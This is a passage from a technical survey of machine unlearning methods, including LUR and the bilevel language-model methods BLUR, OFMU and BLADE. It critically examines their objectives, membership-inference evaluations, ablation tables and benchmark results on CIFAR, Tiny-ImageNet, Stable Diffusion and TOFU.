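On Tiny-ImageNet this attack is weak. The retrained model misclassifies 34.24% of the forget images and only 0.02% of the retained ones, so an attacker who labeled every misclassified image as unseen would identify 34.24% of the forget images with almost no false positives. The reported attack identifies 16.86%. In *Efficient Utility-Preserving Machine Unlearning with Implicit Gradient Surgery* (2025), which also tests forgetting a random tenth of Tiny-ImageNet but with a ResNet-18, the retrained model has a similar forget error of 36.54% and an attack score of 64.57%. If an attack misses unseen images that such a simple rule would identify, its score on the retrained model is easy to match.

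*SMI* (2026) calls the general problem "illusory forgetting", in which an attack fails and the auditor mistakes that failure for successful forgetting by the model. *The Right to be Forgotten in Pruning* (2025) dropped its plan to use membership inference as a measure. The version based on correctness was close to random guessing, and adding or removing a few images from the attack's training data could send the score to 0 or to 1. A good classifier gets nearly all images right, whether or not it has seen them before. The attack has to give all these correctly classified images the same label, and it picks "seen" or "unseen" according to which was slightly more common among such images in its training data.

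High scores can also be misleading. In the whole-class experiments of *Retain-Neutral Surrogates for Min-Max Unlearning* (2026) on Tiny-ImageNet, the fine-tuned model still classifies 26.88% of the forgotten class correctly, yet the attack rates 97.37% of those images as unseen. Cheng and colleagues report a score of 0.99 for their two-stage method and conclude from it that the information about the forget set is gone, but their model still recognises the aquarium fish well enough to avoid the correct answer. The attack relies on the confidence of the model's outputs, and a model can change its outputs on some images while keeping the features that identify them.

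An average over the forget set also doesn't show how exposed each individual is. *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* (2026) distinguishes population-level attacks, such as the one above, from example-level attacks, which test one person's record at a time. The best known example-level attack, LiRA, trains many additional models with and without a given example, measures how that example's presence changes the outputs, and checks which pattern the target model fits. Some versions compare the model before and after unlearning, which can reveal a deletion that neither model would reveal alone. Random forget sets consist mostly of ordinary images, while the privacy risk is concentrated in a few unusual ones, all of which could still be exposed when the average is 12.97%.

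*Improving Unlearning with Model Updates Probably Aligned with Gradients* (2025) uses simple attacks to measure relative improvements because, in published experiments with U-LiRA, the version of LiRA for unlearning, weaker attacks generally ranked the methods in the same order. This seems fair for a method like fine-tuning. It is much less safe for LTU, which trains the model to defeat several attacks that use its outputs and is then tested with another attack that also uses them. An attack that relies on a different signal could easily change the ranking.

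Stronger evidence takes more computing time. LiRA needs many additional models, and even the lighter attacks need a trained classifier or correct labels. *Unlearning Evaluation through Subset Statistical Independence* (2026) proposes a statistical test on the whole forgotten subset at once, which needs no extra training or labels. It fits LTU's setting of bulk deletion, but a result for the subset would not show whether a particular person's data had been forgotten. The relevant experiment for individuals is to run U-LiRA on an LTU model, and nobody seems to have published one.

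## Learning to Unlearn while Retaining (2025): the trial step taken on retained data

LTU takes its trial step on the forget set and tests the copy on retained images. Patel and Qiu's method, Learning to Unlearn while Retaining (LUR), reverses this by taking the trial step on retained images and then computing the forget loss. LUR has no attack models, near-neighbour samplers or gradient projection, and Patel and Qiu compared it with a control that adds the two losses, so their experiments test the trial step more directly than the LTU ablations do.

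### A retain step, then a test of forgetting

For classifiers, the objective is

$$\min_\theta \; L_r(\theta) + L_f(\theta'), \qquad \theta' = \theta - \alpha\nabla L_r(\theta),$$

where $L_r$ is cross-entropy on retained images and $L_f$ is negative cross-entropy on the forget set.

Taken literally, the second term measures whether the data stays forgotten after a little more training on retained data. Training on retained cats moves the model's prediction for a similar forgotten cat back towards "cat", which raises $L_f(\theta')$. The real update therefore favours weights at which training on the other cats does less to restore the forgotten one.

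*How Hard Can It Be?* (2026) analyses the same interaction and shows that a small retain step changes the loss on forget data according to the inner product of the retain and forget gradients. Because the paper uses ordinary cross-entropy on the forget data, a negative product means better forgetting, whereas in LUR, whose forget loss has a minus sign, a positive product does. The product also determines the smallest drop in retained performance that a given improvement in forgetting requires, which is a decent reason to want to change the product.

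LUR's trial step computes the effect of retention on unlearning. Patel and Qiu reverse this when they write that their method "anticipates the effect of unlearning on retention", and their conference slides repeat the idea. Their description fits LTU's trial step instead.

The symmetry derived earlier reconciles the two descriptions only partly. To first order in $\alpha$, both objectives contain the same term, $-\alpha\,\nabla L_f\cdot\nabla L_r$, and the next terms differ:

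$$L_f(\theta-\alpha\nabla L_r) \approx L_f - \alpha\,\nabla L_f\cdot\nabla L_r + \tfrac{\alpha^2}{2}\,\nabla L_r^{\top}H_f\nabla L_r,$$

$$L_r(\theta-\alpha\nabla L_f) \approx L_r - \alpha\,\nabla L_f\cdot\nabla L_r + \tfrac{\alpha^2}{2}\,\nabla L_f^{\top}H_r\nabla L_f.$$

The last term of the second line is the curvature damage that a forgetting step does to retained knowledge, which makes up most of the early harm. LTU's trial loss includes this term, but LUR's does not. At the start, LUR can therefore account for damage to retained knowledge only through the derivative of the trial step, the factor $I-\alpha H_r$, which a first-order implementation drops.

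### Second derivatives, time and memory

The paper doesn't state whether the experiments computed the full meta-gradient, which requires differentiating through the trial step. Patel and Qiu derive their theorem for the full version, and their formula is most naturally read that way. But the paper contains no algorithm listing, and they appear to have released no code.

The memory measurements are also inconclusive. On CIFAR-10, Patel and Qiu report that LUR's peak memory use is 1,118 megabytes higher than SalUn's. A spare copy of a ResNet-18, with about 11 million weights at four bytes each, accounts for only about 45 megabytes of the difference. Storing the trial step's intermediate results could explain the rest, but so could holding a retained batch and a forget batch in memory together. Scissor Hands has no trial step, yet it needs even more memory than LUR.

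Whichever version of LUR produced these timings, its overhead is modest. To forget half of CIFAR-10, LUR takes 3.38 minutes, SalUn 2.70 and Scissor Hands 6.50. To forget half of the identities in the face set, they take 4.29, 3.90 and 5.84 minutes. LUR is faster than Scissor Hands, which projects gradients explicitly, but it uses only about 6% less memory on CIFAR-10. *Efficient Utility-Preserving Machine Unlearning with Implicit Gradient Surgery* makes projection faster by approximating it with a single backward pass.

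### The control that adds the two losses

The control, LUR-b, minimises $L_r(\theta) + L_f(\theta)$. For both LUR and LUR-b, Patel and Qiu prune the network once before unlearning, using the pruning step and sparsity ratios from Scissor Hands. On the two CIFAR datasets, they also ran both versions without pruning. The table gives the average gap to the retrained model over the four standard measures, so lower is better.

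| Data to forget | Plain sum, pruned | Trial step, pruned | Plain sum, unpruned | Trial step, unpruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of CIFAR-10 | 3.15 | 0.89 | 4.48 | 1.55 |
| 50% of CIFAR-10 | 3.51 | 2.62 | 7.32 | 6.12 |
| 10% of CIFAR-100 | 4.28 | 3.96 | 4.08 | 4.00 |
| 50% of CIFAR-100 | 15.64 | 8.07 | 23.60 | 19.80 |
| 10% of face identities | 0.17 | 0.10 | – | – |
| 50% of face identities | 18.70 | 0.95 | – | – |

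The trial step gives the smaller gap in all ten comparisons. In the pruned runs on CIFAR-100 and the face data, it helps much more when half of the data must be forgotten than when a tenth must be. This suggests that simulated updates matter most in hard cases, where it is difficult to forget and retain at once by simply summing the two objectives. CIFAR-10 shows the opposite pattern, with an improvement of 2.26 points at 10% and only 0.89 at 50%.

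The average gap hides what changed, though. These are the underlying figures for the four pruned comparisons with a sizeable difference.

| Data to forget | Version | Error on forget set | Retain accuracy | Test accuracy | Membership inference score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of CIFAR-10 | Retrained | 5.19% | 100.00% | 94.26% | 13.05% |
| | Plain sum | 1.19% | 99.85% | 93.74% | 5.13% |
| | Trial step | 5.52% | 99.21% | 92.95% | 11.93% |
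| 50% of CIFAR-10 | Retrained | 7.83% | 100.00% | 91.71% | 19.13% |
| | Plain sum | 7.27% | 93.83% | 88.99% | 14.55% |
| | Trial step | 6.79% | 97.19% | 90.23% | 13.98% |
| 50% of CIFAR-100 | Retrained | 32.83% | 99.99% | 67.27% | 60.76% |
| | Plain sum | 15.97% | 88.38% | 70.01% | 29.40% |
| | Trial step | 32.68% | 87.18% | 63.02% | 45.69% |
| 50% of face identities | Retrained | 100.00% | 99.98% | 88.09% | 100.00% |
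| | Plain sum | 100.00% | 68.10% | 45.18% | 100.00% |
| | Trial step | 99.75% | 99.97% | 91.64% | 100.00% |

With 10% of CIFAR-10 to forget, the trial step does not protect accuracy. LUR has lower retain and test accuracy than the control. Its gap is smaller only because it forgets more, while the control had barely begun to forget.

The 50% task on CIFAR-10 is better evidence. Both versions forget a similar amount, but LUR's retain accuracy is 3.36 points higher and its test accuracy is 1.24 points higher, a small benefit of the kind the theory predicts. LUR's forget error is about half a point lower, which may account for some of this benefit, but probably not much.

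On CIFAR-100, by contrast, LUR forgets twice as much as the control, and its retain accuracy is only 1.20 points lower. It therefore separates the forget and retained sets much better. The control classifies 84.03% of the forget images and 88.38% of the retained images correctly, so it has degraded on both almost equally, while LUR classifies 67.32% and 87.18% correctly. However, LUR's retain accuracy is still almost 13 points below the retrained model's, and its test accuracy is further from the retrained model's than the control's is.

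On the face images, the control's retained knowledge collapses. Its forget error is already at the 100% maximum, but the forget loss is unbounded and can keep falling as the network degrades. LUR forgets all but a quarter of a percent of the images it is meant to forget and loses essentially none of its retained knowledge.

### How well the control was tuned

If training on the plain sum of the losses ran too long, it might have done well with an earlier stop, and if the model barely forgot, it might have needed a larger step. How informative the control is therefore depends on its settings. Patel and Qiu chose LUR's learning rate from the range $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-2}$. They gave the control the same losses and pruning, but they mention no separate search over its learning rate, number of epochs or the weight on either loss.

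A thorough search seems unlikely given the unpruned runs on CIFAR-10. The control has 0.00% error on the forget set and 100.00% retain accuracy, whether the task is to forget a tenth of the data or half of it, so ten epochs of unlearning had no visible effect. The gradient of negative cross-entropy is tiny on images that the model classifies with near certainty, so at a low learning rate forgetting may never start. A larger step or more weight on the forget loss would very probably have produced some forgetting and a smaller gap.

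The direction of the difference is also odd, because the expansion gives no reason for forgetting to speed up. It predicts that, near the original weights, a trial step slows forgetting in some directions and doesn't affect it in others. On 10% of CIFAR-10, LUR forgets more than the control, with or without pruning, and on half of CIFAR-100 it forgets about twice as much in the pruned runs. Either the two versions ran with different effective settings or something later in the run falls outside the local theory. Reporting both learning rates would have helped distinguish these explanations.

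A fair comparison would give both versions the same number of tuning runs and report each one's best retain accuracy at the same level of forgetting. Without that comparison, the face result shows only that the trial step can prevent a collapse at one group of settings. A well-tuned sum might not have collapsed, so the difference may well be smaller than 17.75 points.

### Pruning, competitors and a possible re-run

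Patel and Qiu conclude from the unpruned runs that gradient alignment "alone drives the observed performance gains". Their results contradict this when half the data has to be forgotten, because pruning then reduces the gap more than the trial step does. On CIFAR-10, adding pruning to LUR cuts the gap from 6.12 to 2.62, while adding the trial step to the pruned control cuts it from 3.51 to 2.62. On CIFAR-100, pruning cuts the gap by 11.73 points and the trial step by 7.57. When only a tenth of the data has to be forgotten, the trial step contributes more than pruning on both datasets, though on CIFAR-100 both contributions are tiny (0.32 points for the trial step and 0.04 for pruning).

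Pruning may also change the effect of the trial step. A freshly pruned network presumably fits the retained data less well, so $\nabla L_r$ is no longer close to zero at the first update. The trial step then moves the copy even at that update, and even a first-order implementation would add something to the gradient.

The main text also overstates LUR's lead over other methods. Patel and Qiu write that in the 50% tasks it "consistently achieves the lowest average absolute gap", but on CIFAR-10 SalUn's gap is 2.18 and LUR's is 2.62. SalUn's gap is smaller because its membership inference score is 0.17 points from the retrained model's, while LUR's is 5.15 points away. LUR is closer to the retrained model on retain accuracy (97.19% against SalUn's 95.02%) and test accuracy (90.23% against 88.15%), so someone who cares mostly about retained performance could reasonably prefer it here. When the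 task is to forget a tenth of CIFAR-100, LUR leads Scissor Hands by only 0.15 points. Patel and Qiu rely on experiments by Scissor Hands' developers for the competing methods' results.

*Reference-Guided Machine Unlearning* (2026) may contain an independent check. It includes a baseline labelled LUR, very probably this method, on data where the retrained model reaches 94.34% test accuracy, about what one expects on CIFAR-10. When 1% of the data has to be forgotten, the baseline falls to 74.07% retain accuracy and 72.21% test accuracy, and its average gap is 17.59, compared with 3.88 for the original model. At 10% it does much better, with 96.20% retain accuracy, 90.56% test accuracy and a gap of 2.90, though both accuracies are still lower than those Patel and Qiu report for CIFAR-10. The gaps can't be compared between the two papers because they use different membership attacks. The poor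 result at 1% may come from settings that suit only a larger forget set, and researchers rarely tune a competitor's method as carefully as their own. It still matters, because a privacy request usually concerns far less than a tenth of the data.

### Gradient similarity and the size of the trial step

If the gradient-conflict explanation is right, the two gradients should point in more similar directions under LUR than under the plain sum. Patel and Qiu tracked the cosine between them in the network's penultimate layer during unlearning on both CIFAR datasets, and report higher similarity with the trial step. The effect is small. Their plots span cosines from about −0.1 to 0.1, and a cosine of 0.1 corresponds to an angle of 84 degrees, so the gradients stay nearly perpendicular throughout. The paper therefore overstates the result when it calls LUR's trajectory "conflict-free". The measurement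 also covers only one layer, and the two runs may have forgotten different amounts by the same iteration, which would itself change the angle.

At the best trial step, $\alpha = 0.01$, the factor $1-\alpha h$ leaves 99% of the forget gradient in a direction where the retain loss has curvature $h = 1$, and halves it only where the curvature is 50. Each update therefore gives little protection except in very sharp directions. The protection can build up over the 1,700 or so updates of a CIFAR run, but the paper includes no measurements of these curvatures, which makes it harder to attribute a large difference between two runs to the trial step.

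It is also impractical to choose $\alpha$ by the gap to the retrained model, as in the paper's plot of gap against $\alpha$, because anyone who has the retrained model no longer needs to unlearn. A developer would have to carry over a value from another task.

### Forgetting in image generators

Patel and Qiu also apply LUR to diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step to produce an image that matches a prompt. Let $\varepsilon_\theta(x_t \mid c)$ be the noise that the network predicts in a partly noisy image $x_t$, given the prompt $c$. The retain loss is the usual error in predicting the noise. The forget loss is

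$$L_f = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \varepsilon_\theta(x_t \mid c') - \varepsilon_\theta(x_t \mid c)\rVert^2,$$

where $c$ is the prompt to forget and $c'$ is a different one. Minimising it makes the network respond to "church", say, as it would to "parachute". Unlike negative cross-entropy, this loss can't go below zero.

The experiments measure forgetting as the percentage of images generated for the forgotten prompt that an external classifier does *not* recognise as the forgotten class. They measure the quality of the other images with Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images, with lower scores being better. For a small generator trained on CIFAR-10, LUR and SalUn both reach 100% forgetting, with FIDs of 9.76 and 11.25 respectively. The retrained model's FID is 11.69, so LUR's better score is further from the retrained model's than SalUn's is.

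A harder test uses Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, and ten ImageNet classes, forgotten one at a time. On average, LUR scores 99.96% forgetting with an FID of 0.98, and SalUn scores 99.82% with 1.22. SalUn adds the two losses without a trial step, so it serves as a rough control for that step. But LUR has the lower FID for only five of the ten classes, and nearly three quarters of its total lead comes from the tench class (0.74 against 2.53). When Patel and Qiu removed the mask that restricts both methods to selected weights, LUR did better on seven classes and averaged 1.14 against 1.36, but it did far worse on churches (2.74 against 0.94). The tables don't report variation across repeated runs, so LUR's advantage is plausible but uncertain.

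The last experiment removes nudity from Stable Diffusion. Patel and Qiu generated 800 images from the prompt "a photo of a nude person" and 800 from "a photo of a person wearing clothes", and trained the model for one epoch to replace the first concept with the second. (Their appendix labels the nude images as the retain set and the clothed ones as the forget set, which must be a mistake.) They then tested the model on a set of prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images, and a nudity detector flagged only feet in the results.

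The drawback was a clear loss of quality on unrelated prompts, such as sheep walking on grass or a room with two desks. The next table gives FID and the CLIP score, which measures how well an image matches its prompt (higher is better).

| Model | FID on unrelated prompts | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|
| Original Stable Diffusion | 16.65 | 0.311 |
| Scissor Hands | 22.23 | 0.304 |
| LUR | 26.54 | 0.301 |
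| SalUn | 27.78 | 0.299 |

LUR raises FID by 9.89 points and SalUn raises it by 11.13, so the trial step is associated with only about 11% less damage. Scissor Hands, which uses an explicit projection, does slightly more than half as much damage as LUR.

The choice of retained images probably explains a good part of this. For this run, Patel and Qiu describe only the 800 pictures of clothed people. A trial step on those pictures gives information about how to keep drawing clothed people, but very little about sheep or desks. Whatever the order of the two losses, the meta-gradient can protect only knowledge that the retained batch covers, and 800 pictures of clothed people leave out much of what a general-purpose image model can draw.

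## Bilevel unlearning in language models: which objective belongs in the inner loop

LTU and LUR take a trial step on a temporary copy of the model, test the copy and discard it. Language-model researchers more often treat unlearning as bilevel optimisation, with one objective nested inside the other, and they disagree about which objective belongs inside. Forgetting is the inner objective in Reisizadeh and colleagues' method, BLUR, and in *OFMU* (Asif and Amiri, 2025). Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee (2026) make retention the inner objective in *BLADE* and argue that the opposite order is unstable.

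All three formulations are bilevel, but none of the algorithms is MAML-style. BLUR has no inner loop. OFMU and BLADE have one, but they keep its updates to the real weights and do not backpropagate the outer gradient through those updates.

### BLUR: forgetting at the lower level

BLUR's objective is

$$\min_{\theta \in \Theta} L_r(\theta), \qquad \Theta = \arg\min_{\theta} L_f(\theta).$$

The upper level optimizes retention, but only among the weights that forget as well as possible. Reisizadeh and colleagues reason that unlearning is usually done to meet a legal or ethical demand, so incomplete removal is unacceptable however useful the model remains. They add that the reverse order did worse in their tests, but they show no results for it.

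The algorithm approximates this objective with a single combined update. It descends along

$$u = \gamma \nabla L_f + \Big(\nabla L_r - \frac{\nabla L_f \cdot \nabla L_r}{\lVert \nabla L_f\rVert^2}\,\nabla L_f\Big),$$

where $\gamma > 0$ sets the pace of forgetting. The bracket removes the part of the retain gradient that lies along the forget gradient, so to first order retention can neither slow forgetting down nor speed it up. Both gradients come from the same weights, and the update needs no second derivatives.

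LTU also uses a projection, but it protects the gradient from its retained-data loop, whereas BLUR's protects forgetting. If the gradients $(1, 0)$ and $(-0.5, 1)$ from the earlier example are the retain and forget gradients, LTU's projection gives progress of 1 on retention and 0.5 on forgetting. BLUR with $\gamma = 1$ moves along $(0.3, 1.4)$, which gives 0.3 on retention and 1.25 on forgetting.

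The retain gradient is close to zero when unlearning starts, so BLUR takes almost the same first step as the plain sum. In the earlier example with two weights, both methods move to $(0.1, 0.1)$. BLUR then keeps forgetting at a constant 0.2 per step, and the shared weight drifts to 0.5, twice as far as under the plain sum. A plain sum with half the retain weight would settle at the same point. BLUR is in effect a weighted sum whose weight changes at every step, and the change favours forgetting whenever the gradients conflict.

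Reisizadeh and colleagues argue that a fixed weight cannot balance the forget and retain losses. They tracked the gradients of the two losses while NPO unlearned a set of news articles, and found the cosine between them mostly negative, with the update favouring first one loss and then the other. That is good evidence of conflict in a language model. Their toy example is less convincing, because a fixed weight solves it. The problem is to find the number closest to 2 among those that minimise $|\theta-1|+|\theta+1|$, and the answer is 1. The weighted sum $(\theta-2)^2 + \lambda(|\theta-1|+|\theta+1|)$ also has its minimum at exactly 1 for every $\lambda \ge 1$. For smooth losses, however, a weighted sum generally only approaches the bilevel answer as the weight grows.

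The strict formulation also fits NPO badly. A language model assigns every answer at least a tiny probability, so the NPO loss approaches zero without reaching it, and $\Theta$ is empty. The convergence theorem guarantees only that the forget gradient shrinks towards zero on average. With NPO, that happens as the probability of the forgotten answers goes to zero, which is lower than retraining would make it. In practice, the number of epochs and the learning rate determine where BLUR stops.

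### OFMU: forgetting by ascent, with a penalty

OFMU uses ordinary cross-entropy as its forget loss, so forgetting means raising $L_f$. Its inner objective is

$$\Phi(\theta) = L_f(\theta) - \beta\cos(\nabla L_f, \nabla L_r),$$

and its outer problem is to minimise $L_r$ among the weights that maximise $\Phi$. With this sign convention, a positive cosine means that raising the forget loss also raises the retain loss. Subtracting the cosine therefore serves the same aim as the gradient product in LTU and LUR, except that OFMU writes the term into the objective explicitly and normalises it. Asif and Amiri say that the term decorrelates the gradients, but it goes on rewarding the model below zero, until the two gradients point in opposite directions.

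Solving the inner problem fully at every step would take far too much computation. Asif and Amiri replace it with a condition that any maximum must satisfy, namely that the gradient of $\Phi$ is zero, and penalise violations:

$$F(\theta) = L_r(\theta) + \rho\,\lVert\nabla\Phi(\theta)\rVert^2.$$

Each round begins with $T = 5$ ascent steps on $\Phi$, which end at $\theta_{\text{in}}$. The outer step then moves from $\theta_{\text{in}}$ to $\theta_{\text{in}} - \eta\,\nabla F(\theta_{\text{in}})$. MAML, which uses similar notation, would instead apply its update to the original weights. The second derivatives in $\nabla F$ come from the penalty term, $2\rho\,\nabla^2\Phi\,\nabla\Phi$. They describe the curvature at $\theta_{\text{in}}$ but not how the five steps would have changed if they had started from different weights.

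Asif and Amiri give the same kind of reason for this order as Reisizadeh and colleagues do. They write that if a model still has the harmful content, its other abilities are irrelevant for safety or compliance, whereas utility can be restored once the model has forgotten that content.

A weakness of the penalty is that the gradient of $L_f$ is also zero at a minimum, and a model that has memorised the forget set sits close to one. Leaving the cosine aside, the original model therefore nearly satisfies the condition without having forgotten anything. Near that minimum, the forget loss is approximately $\tfrac12 h x^2$, where $x$ is the distance from the memorised weights, and the penalty is $\rho h^2 x^2$, so descending on the penalty moves the model back towards those weights. Asif and Amiri acknowledge that the method may reach a minimum or a saddle point, and rely on the ascent steps to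 push it towards a maximum.

Their convergence guarantees do not establish which objective belongs in the inner loop. The lemma on the inner loop assumes that $\Phi$ is convex and has a maximum, but a convex function with a maximum over all possible weights is constant. The proof uses the inequality for concave functions. The bound for the non-convex case contains a constant term, $2G_r^2$, that more iterations do not reduce. Here $G_r$ is the largest possible length of the retain gradient.

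### BLADE: retention inside, forgetting under a budget

BLADE minimises a forget loss subject to the retain loss $L_r$ staying within a budget $\varepsilon$. Let $r = L_r - \varepsilon$ be the amount by which the retain loss exceeds the budget. The simplest way to enforce the limit is to add a penalty $\frac{\rho}{2}r^2$ whenever $r$ is positive. But this penalty takes effect only when the retain loss is over budget, so training settles at a point where it is still over.

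Suppose that lowering the forget loss by one unit raises the retain loss by one unit, so $L_f = -L_r$, and let the retain-loss budget be 0.1. With $\rho = 10$, the forget loss has a gradient of magnitude 1 with respect to $L_r$, and the penalty has an opposing gradient of magnitude $10r$, where $r$ is the excess over the budget. The two balance at $r = 0.1$, where the retain loss is twice the budget. A larger $\rho$ shrinks the excess but never removes it, and very large values make training unstable.

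A Lagrangian adds $\lambda r$ instead, which penalizes each unit of retain loss by $\lambda$. In the example, $\lambda = 1$ exactly offsets the push towards forgetting, but in a real problem the right value isn't known in advance. An augmented Lagrangian combines the two terms and adjusts $\lambda$ according to the violation, setting $\lambda \leftarrow \lambda + \rho r$ after each round. If $\lambda$ starts at 0, the first round of the example ends at $r = 0.1$, so $\lambda$ rises to $10 \times 0.1 = 1$. In the second round, $\lambda$ offsets the whole push, and the model meets the budget exactly. Cheng and colleagues used this technique to protect the remote classes in their aquarium-fish experiment.

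BLADE's outer loss is

$$L_f + \lambda r + \frac{\rho}{2}\max(0, r)^2,$$

and it changes $\lambda$ asymmetrically. When the model is over budget, $\lambda$ rises by $\rho|r|$. When the model is within budget, $\lambda$ falls by only a tenth as much. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues say that this protection "permanently ratchets" after a violation, but $\lambda$ does come down slowly, and in one of their experiments it declined for most of the run. The retain loss also varies from batch to batch, and the asymmetry makes a small excess count for as much as a tenfold larger surplus. The model therefore has to stay below the stated budget on average before $\lambda$ stops rising.

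BLADE sets the budget to a multiple of the initial retain loss. On TOFU the multiple is 0.85, so the model begins over budget and has to improve on retained data. On MUSE, a benchmark of news articles and Harry Potter books, it is 3.2, so the retain loss may more than triple. The term $\lambda r$ acts even within budget and $\lambda$ starts at 1, so the outer step is close to an ordinary weighted sum until the first violation.

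The forget loss is a clamped entropy. For every token in the forget set, BLADE raises the entropy of the model's prediction until it reaches 70% of the maximum. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, that is the entropy of an even choice among about 1,400 of them. Past this threshold the gradient is exactly zero, whereas NPO's gradient only shrinks. BLADE also freezes the original weights and trains only a LoRA adapter, which adds a product of two thin matrices to each weight matrix, so only about 0.2% of the parameters can change.

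Each round takes $K = 3$ steps on the retain loss, followed by one step on the outer loss and an update of $\lambda$. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues argue for this order on optimisation grounds. Forgetting is destructive, so putting it in the inner loop would mean taking several unopposed destructive steps in a row, and the single outer step might not be able to repair the damage.

### Kept steps, simulated steps and the meaning of order

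| | BLUR | OFMU | BLADE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inner or lower objective | Forget | Forget, with a penalty on similar gradients | Retain |
| Outer or upper objective | Retain | Retain, plus the penalty on $\nabla\Phi$ | Forget, within a retain budget |
| Inner steps per round | None | 5 | 3 |
| Fate of the inner steps | – | Kept | Kept |
| Gradient through the inner steps | – | No | No |
| Second derivatives | No | Yes, from the cosine and the penalty | No |

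If BLADE simulated its retain steps and differentiated through them, it would be a version of LUR with several steps. After $K$ trial steps of size $\alpha$ from $\theta_0 = \theta$, the meta-gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta L_f(\theta_K) = (I-\alpha H_r(\theta_0))\cdots(I-\alpha H_r(\theta_{K-1}))\,\nabla L_f(\theta_K).$$

Along a direction where the retain loss has constant curvature $h$, the trial multiplies the forget gradient by $(1-\alpha h)^K$. At $\alpha = 0.01$ and $h = 50$, one step halves the gradient and three steps cut it to an eighth. More trial steps therefore give stronger protection, but the software must store the intermediate results of every step.

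Retain steps that stay in place repair damage after a forgetting step, whereas simulated retain steps can reduce it in advance. In the two-weight example, three simulated steps would reduce the first movement of the shared weight from 0.1 to 0.0216, since $0.6^3 = 0.216$. Three real steps have no effect at that point because the retain gradient is zero, so the forgetting step moves the shared weight by the full 0.1. The three real steps in the next round then shrink this damage to 0.0216. In the long run, the shared weight alternates between 0.128 after each forgetting step and 0.028 after each repair.

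BLADE alternates three retain steps with one forgetting step, and OFMU alternates five forgetting steps with one retain step. Because the steps are kept, which kind came first makes almost no difference over hundreds of rounds. The result depends on how many steps of each kind a round contains, how large they are, which objective has a constraint, and which kind of step comes last. BLADE ends on its forgetting step, so in the two-weight example it would stop with the shared weight at 0.128, although one more repair loop would bring it down to 0.028.

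The arguments for the two orders also address different questions. Reisizadeh and colleagues, like Asif and Amiri, ask which goal should take priority if a model cannot meet both, while Toufikuzzaman and colleagues ask which order keeps training stable. But BLADE's budget also gives retention priority, since it allows only as much forgetting as the retain budget permits.

### What BLADE's ablations show about its inner loop

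Toufikuzzaman and colleagues removed or changed one part of BLADE at a time on the Harry Potter task, using Llama-2-7B and one random seed. The first three score columns measure correct answers about the forgotten books, word-for-word recall of them, and correct answers about retained text. The last column is the harmonic mean of the retained-text score and the complements of the other two scores, so a low value for any of these three terms lowers it sharply.

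| Version | Forgotten knowledge | Verbatim recall | Retained knowledge | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full BLADE | 0.110 | 0.000 | 0.658 | 0.823 |
| No inner loop ($K = 0$) | 0.072 | 0.000 | 0.631 | 0.819 |
| No clamp on the entropy | 0.161 | 0.003 | 0.604 | 0.780 |
| Roles swapped (forgetting inside) | 0.372 | 0.643 | 0.651 | 0.506 |
| Full fine-tuning in place of LoRA | 0.002 | 0.000 | 0.306 | 0.459 |
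| No constraint ($\lambda = \rho = 0$) | 0.000 | 0.002 | 0.092 | 0.233 |

On this task, the inner loop adds 0.004 to the harmonic mean. The full method's score varies by about 0.01 between seeds, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Without the loop, BLADE keeps slightly less knowledge and forgets slightly more.

The settings suggest that this is because the inner loop can move the weights much less than the outer step. The inner loop takes plain gradient steps with a learning rate of 0.0002, and gradients are clipped to a length of 1. For a gradient of that length, three steps lower the retain loss by about 0.0006 and move the weights a total distance of at most 0.0006. The outer step uses Adam, which rescales the gradient of each weight separately, so a learning rate of 0.00003 can move every adapter weight by about that much. With roughly 14 million adapter weights, the total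 distance is about 0.11, nearly 200 times what the three inner steps can cover. Learning rates for the two kinds of step aren't comparable, although Toufikuzzaman and colleagues call the inner loop the faster one because its learning rate is higher.

The swapped version scores far lower, at 0.506, because it forgot too little. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues take the low score as confirmation of the repair-first principle, but they argue that forgetting in the inner loop will wreck retained knowledge, and retained knowledge hardly changed (0.651 against 0.658). They report that $\lambda$ diverged and the constraint overpowered forgetting. If the swapped version also kept the inner loop's optimiser and learning rate, its forgetting steps were tiny as well. A fair test of the order would tune the step sizes separately for each arrangement and compare retained knowledge at the same level of forgetting.

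Removing the constraint does the most damage of the changes in the table. Setting $\lambda$ and $\rho$ to zero removes the retain loss from the outer step, and the three inner steps, which were still running, could not protect retained knowledge alone. The retain term in the outer loss therefore provides nearly all the protection. This row does not show that an *adaptive* weight is necessary, because the natural control, a constant and well-tuned $\lambda$, is missing.

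Toufikuzzaman and colleagues expect the inner loop to matter more when forgotten and retained knowledge are more entangled. They compared $K = 0$, 3 and 6 on the MUSE news articles at eight budgets, and report that three steps consistently beat none and six brought no further gain, though they give the results only as a plot. Word statistics fit their explanation, since the forget and retain sets have a cosine similarity of 0.957 for the news and 0.391 for the books. However, the books overlap more in names of people and places (0.266 against 0.191). Both measures compare the texts rather than the model's representations, and the two tasks differ in many other ways. The expectation is plausible but has only one supporting example so far.

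### TOFU results across the three papers

All three methods have TOFU results for forgetting 5% or 10% of the invented authors with the same 1-billion-parameter model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. Forget quality is the p-value of a test that compares the unlearned model's answers with the retrained model's. Utility measures performance on everything else, and the retrained model scores about 0.60.

| Experiments by | Method | Forget quality, 5% | Utility, 5% | Forget quality, 10% | Utility, 10% |
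|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reisizadeh and colleagues | NPO | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.08 | 0.51 |
| | BLUR with NPO loss | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.55 |
| Asif and Amiri | NPO | 0.14 | 0.46 | 0.02 | 0.46 |
| | OFMU | 0.15 | 0.61 | 0.41 | 0.60 |
| Toufikuzzaman and colleagues | NPO | – | 0.45 | – | 0.39 |
| | BLUR with NPO loss | – | 0.52 | – | 0.09 |
| | BLADE | – | 0.60 | – | 0.59 |

BLUR and NPO share a forget loss here, so the first experiment compares them on nearly equal terms. BLUR improves on NPO in both forgetting and utility. But Reisizadeh and colleagues searched over $\gamma$ and the NPO constant for BLUR and left NPO's retain weight at 1. Forget quality also exaggerates differences at the top of its range, where p-values of 0.41 and 0.91 both mean that the test found no clear difference from the retrained model.

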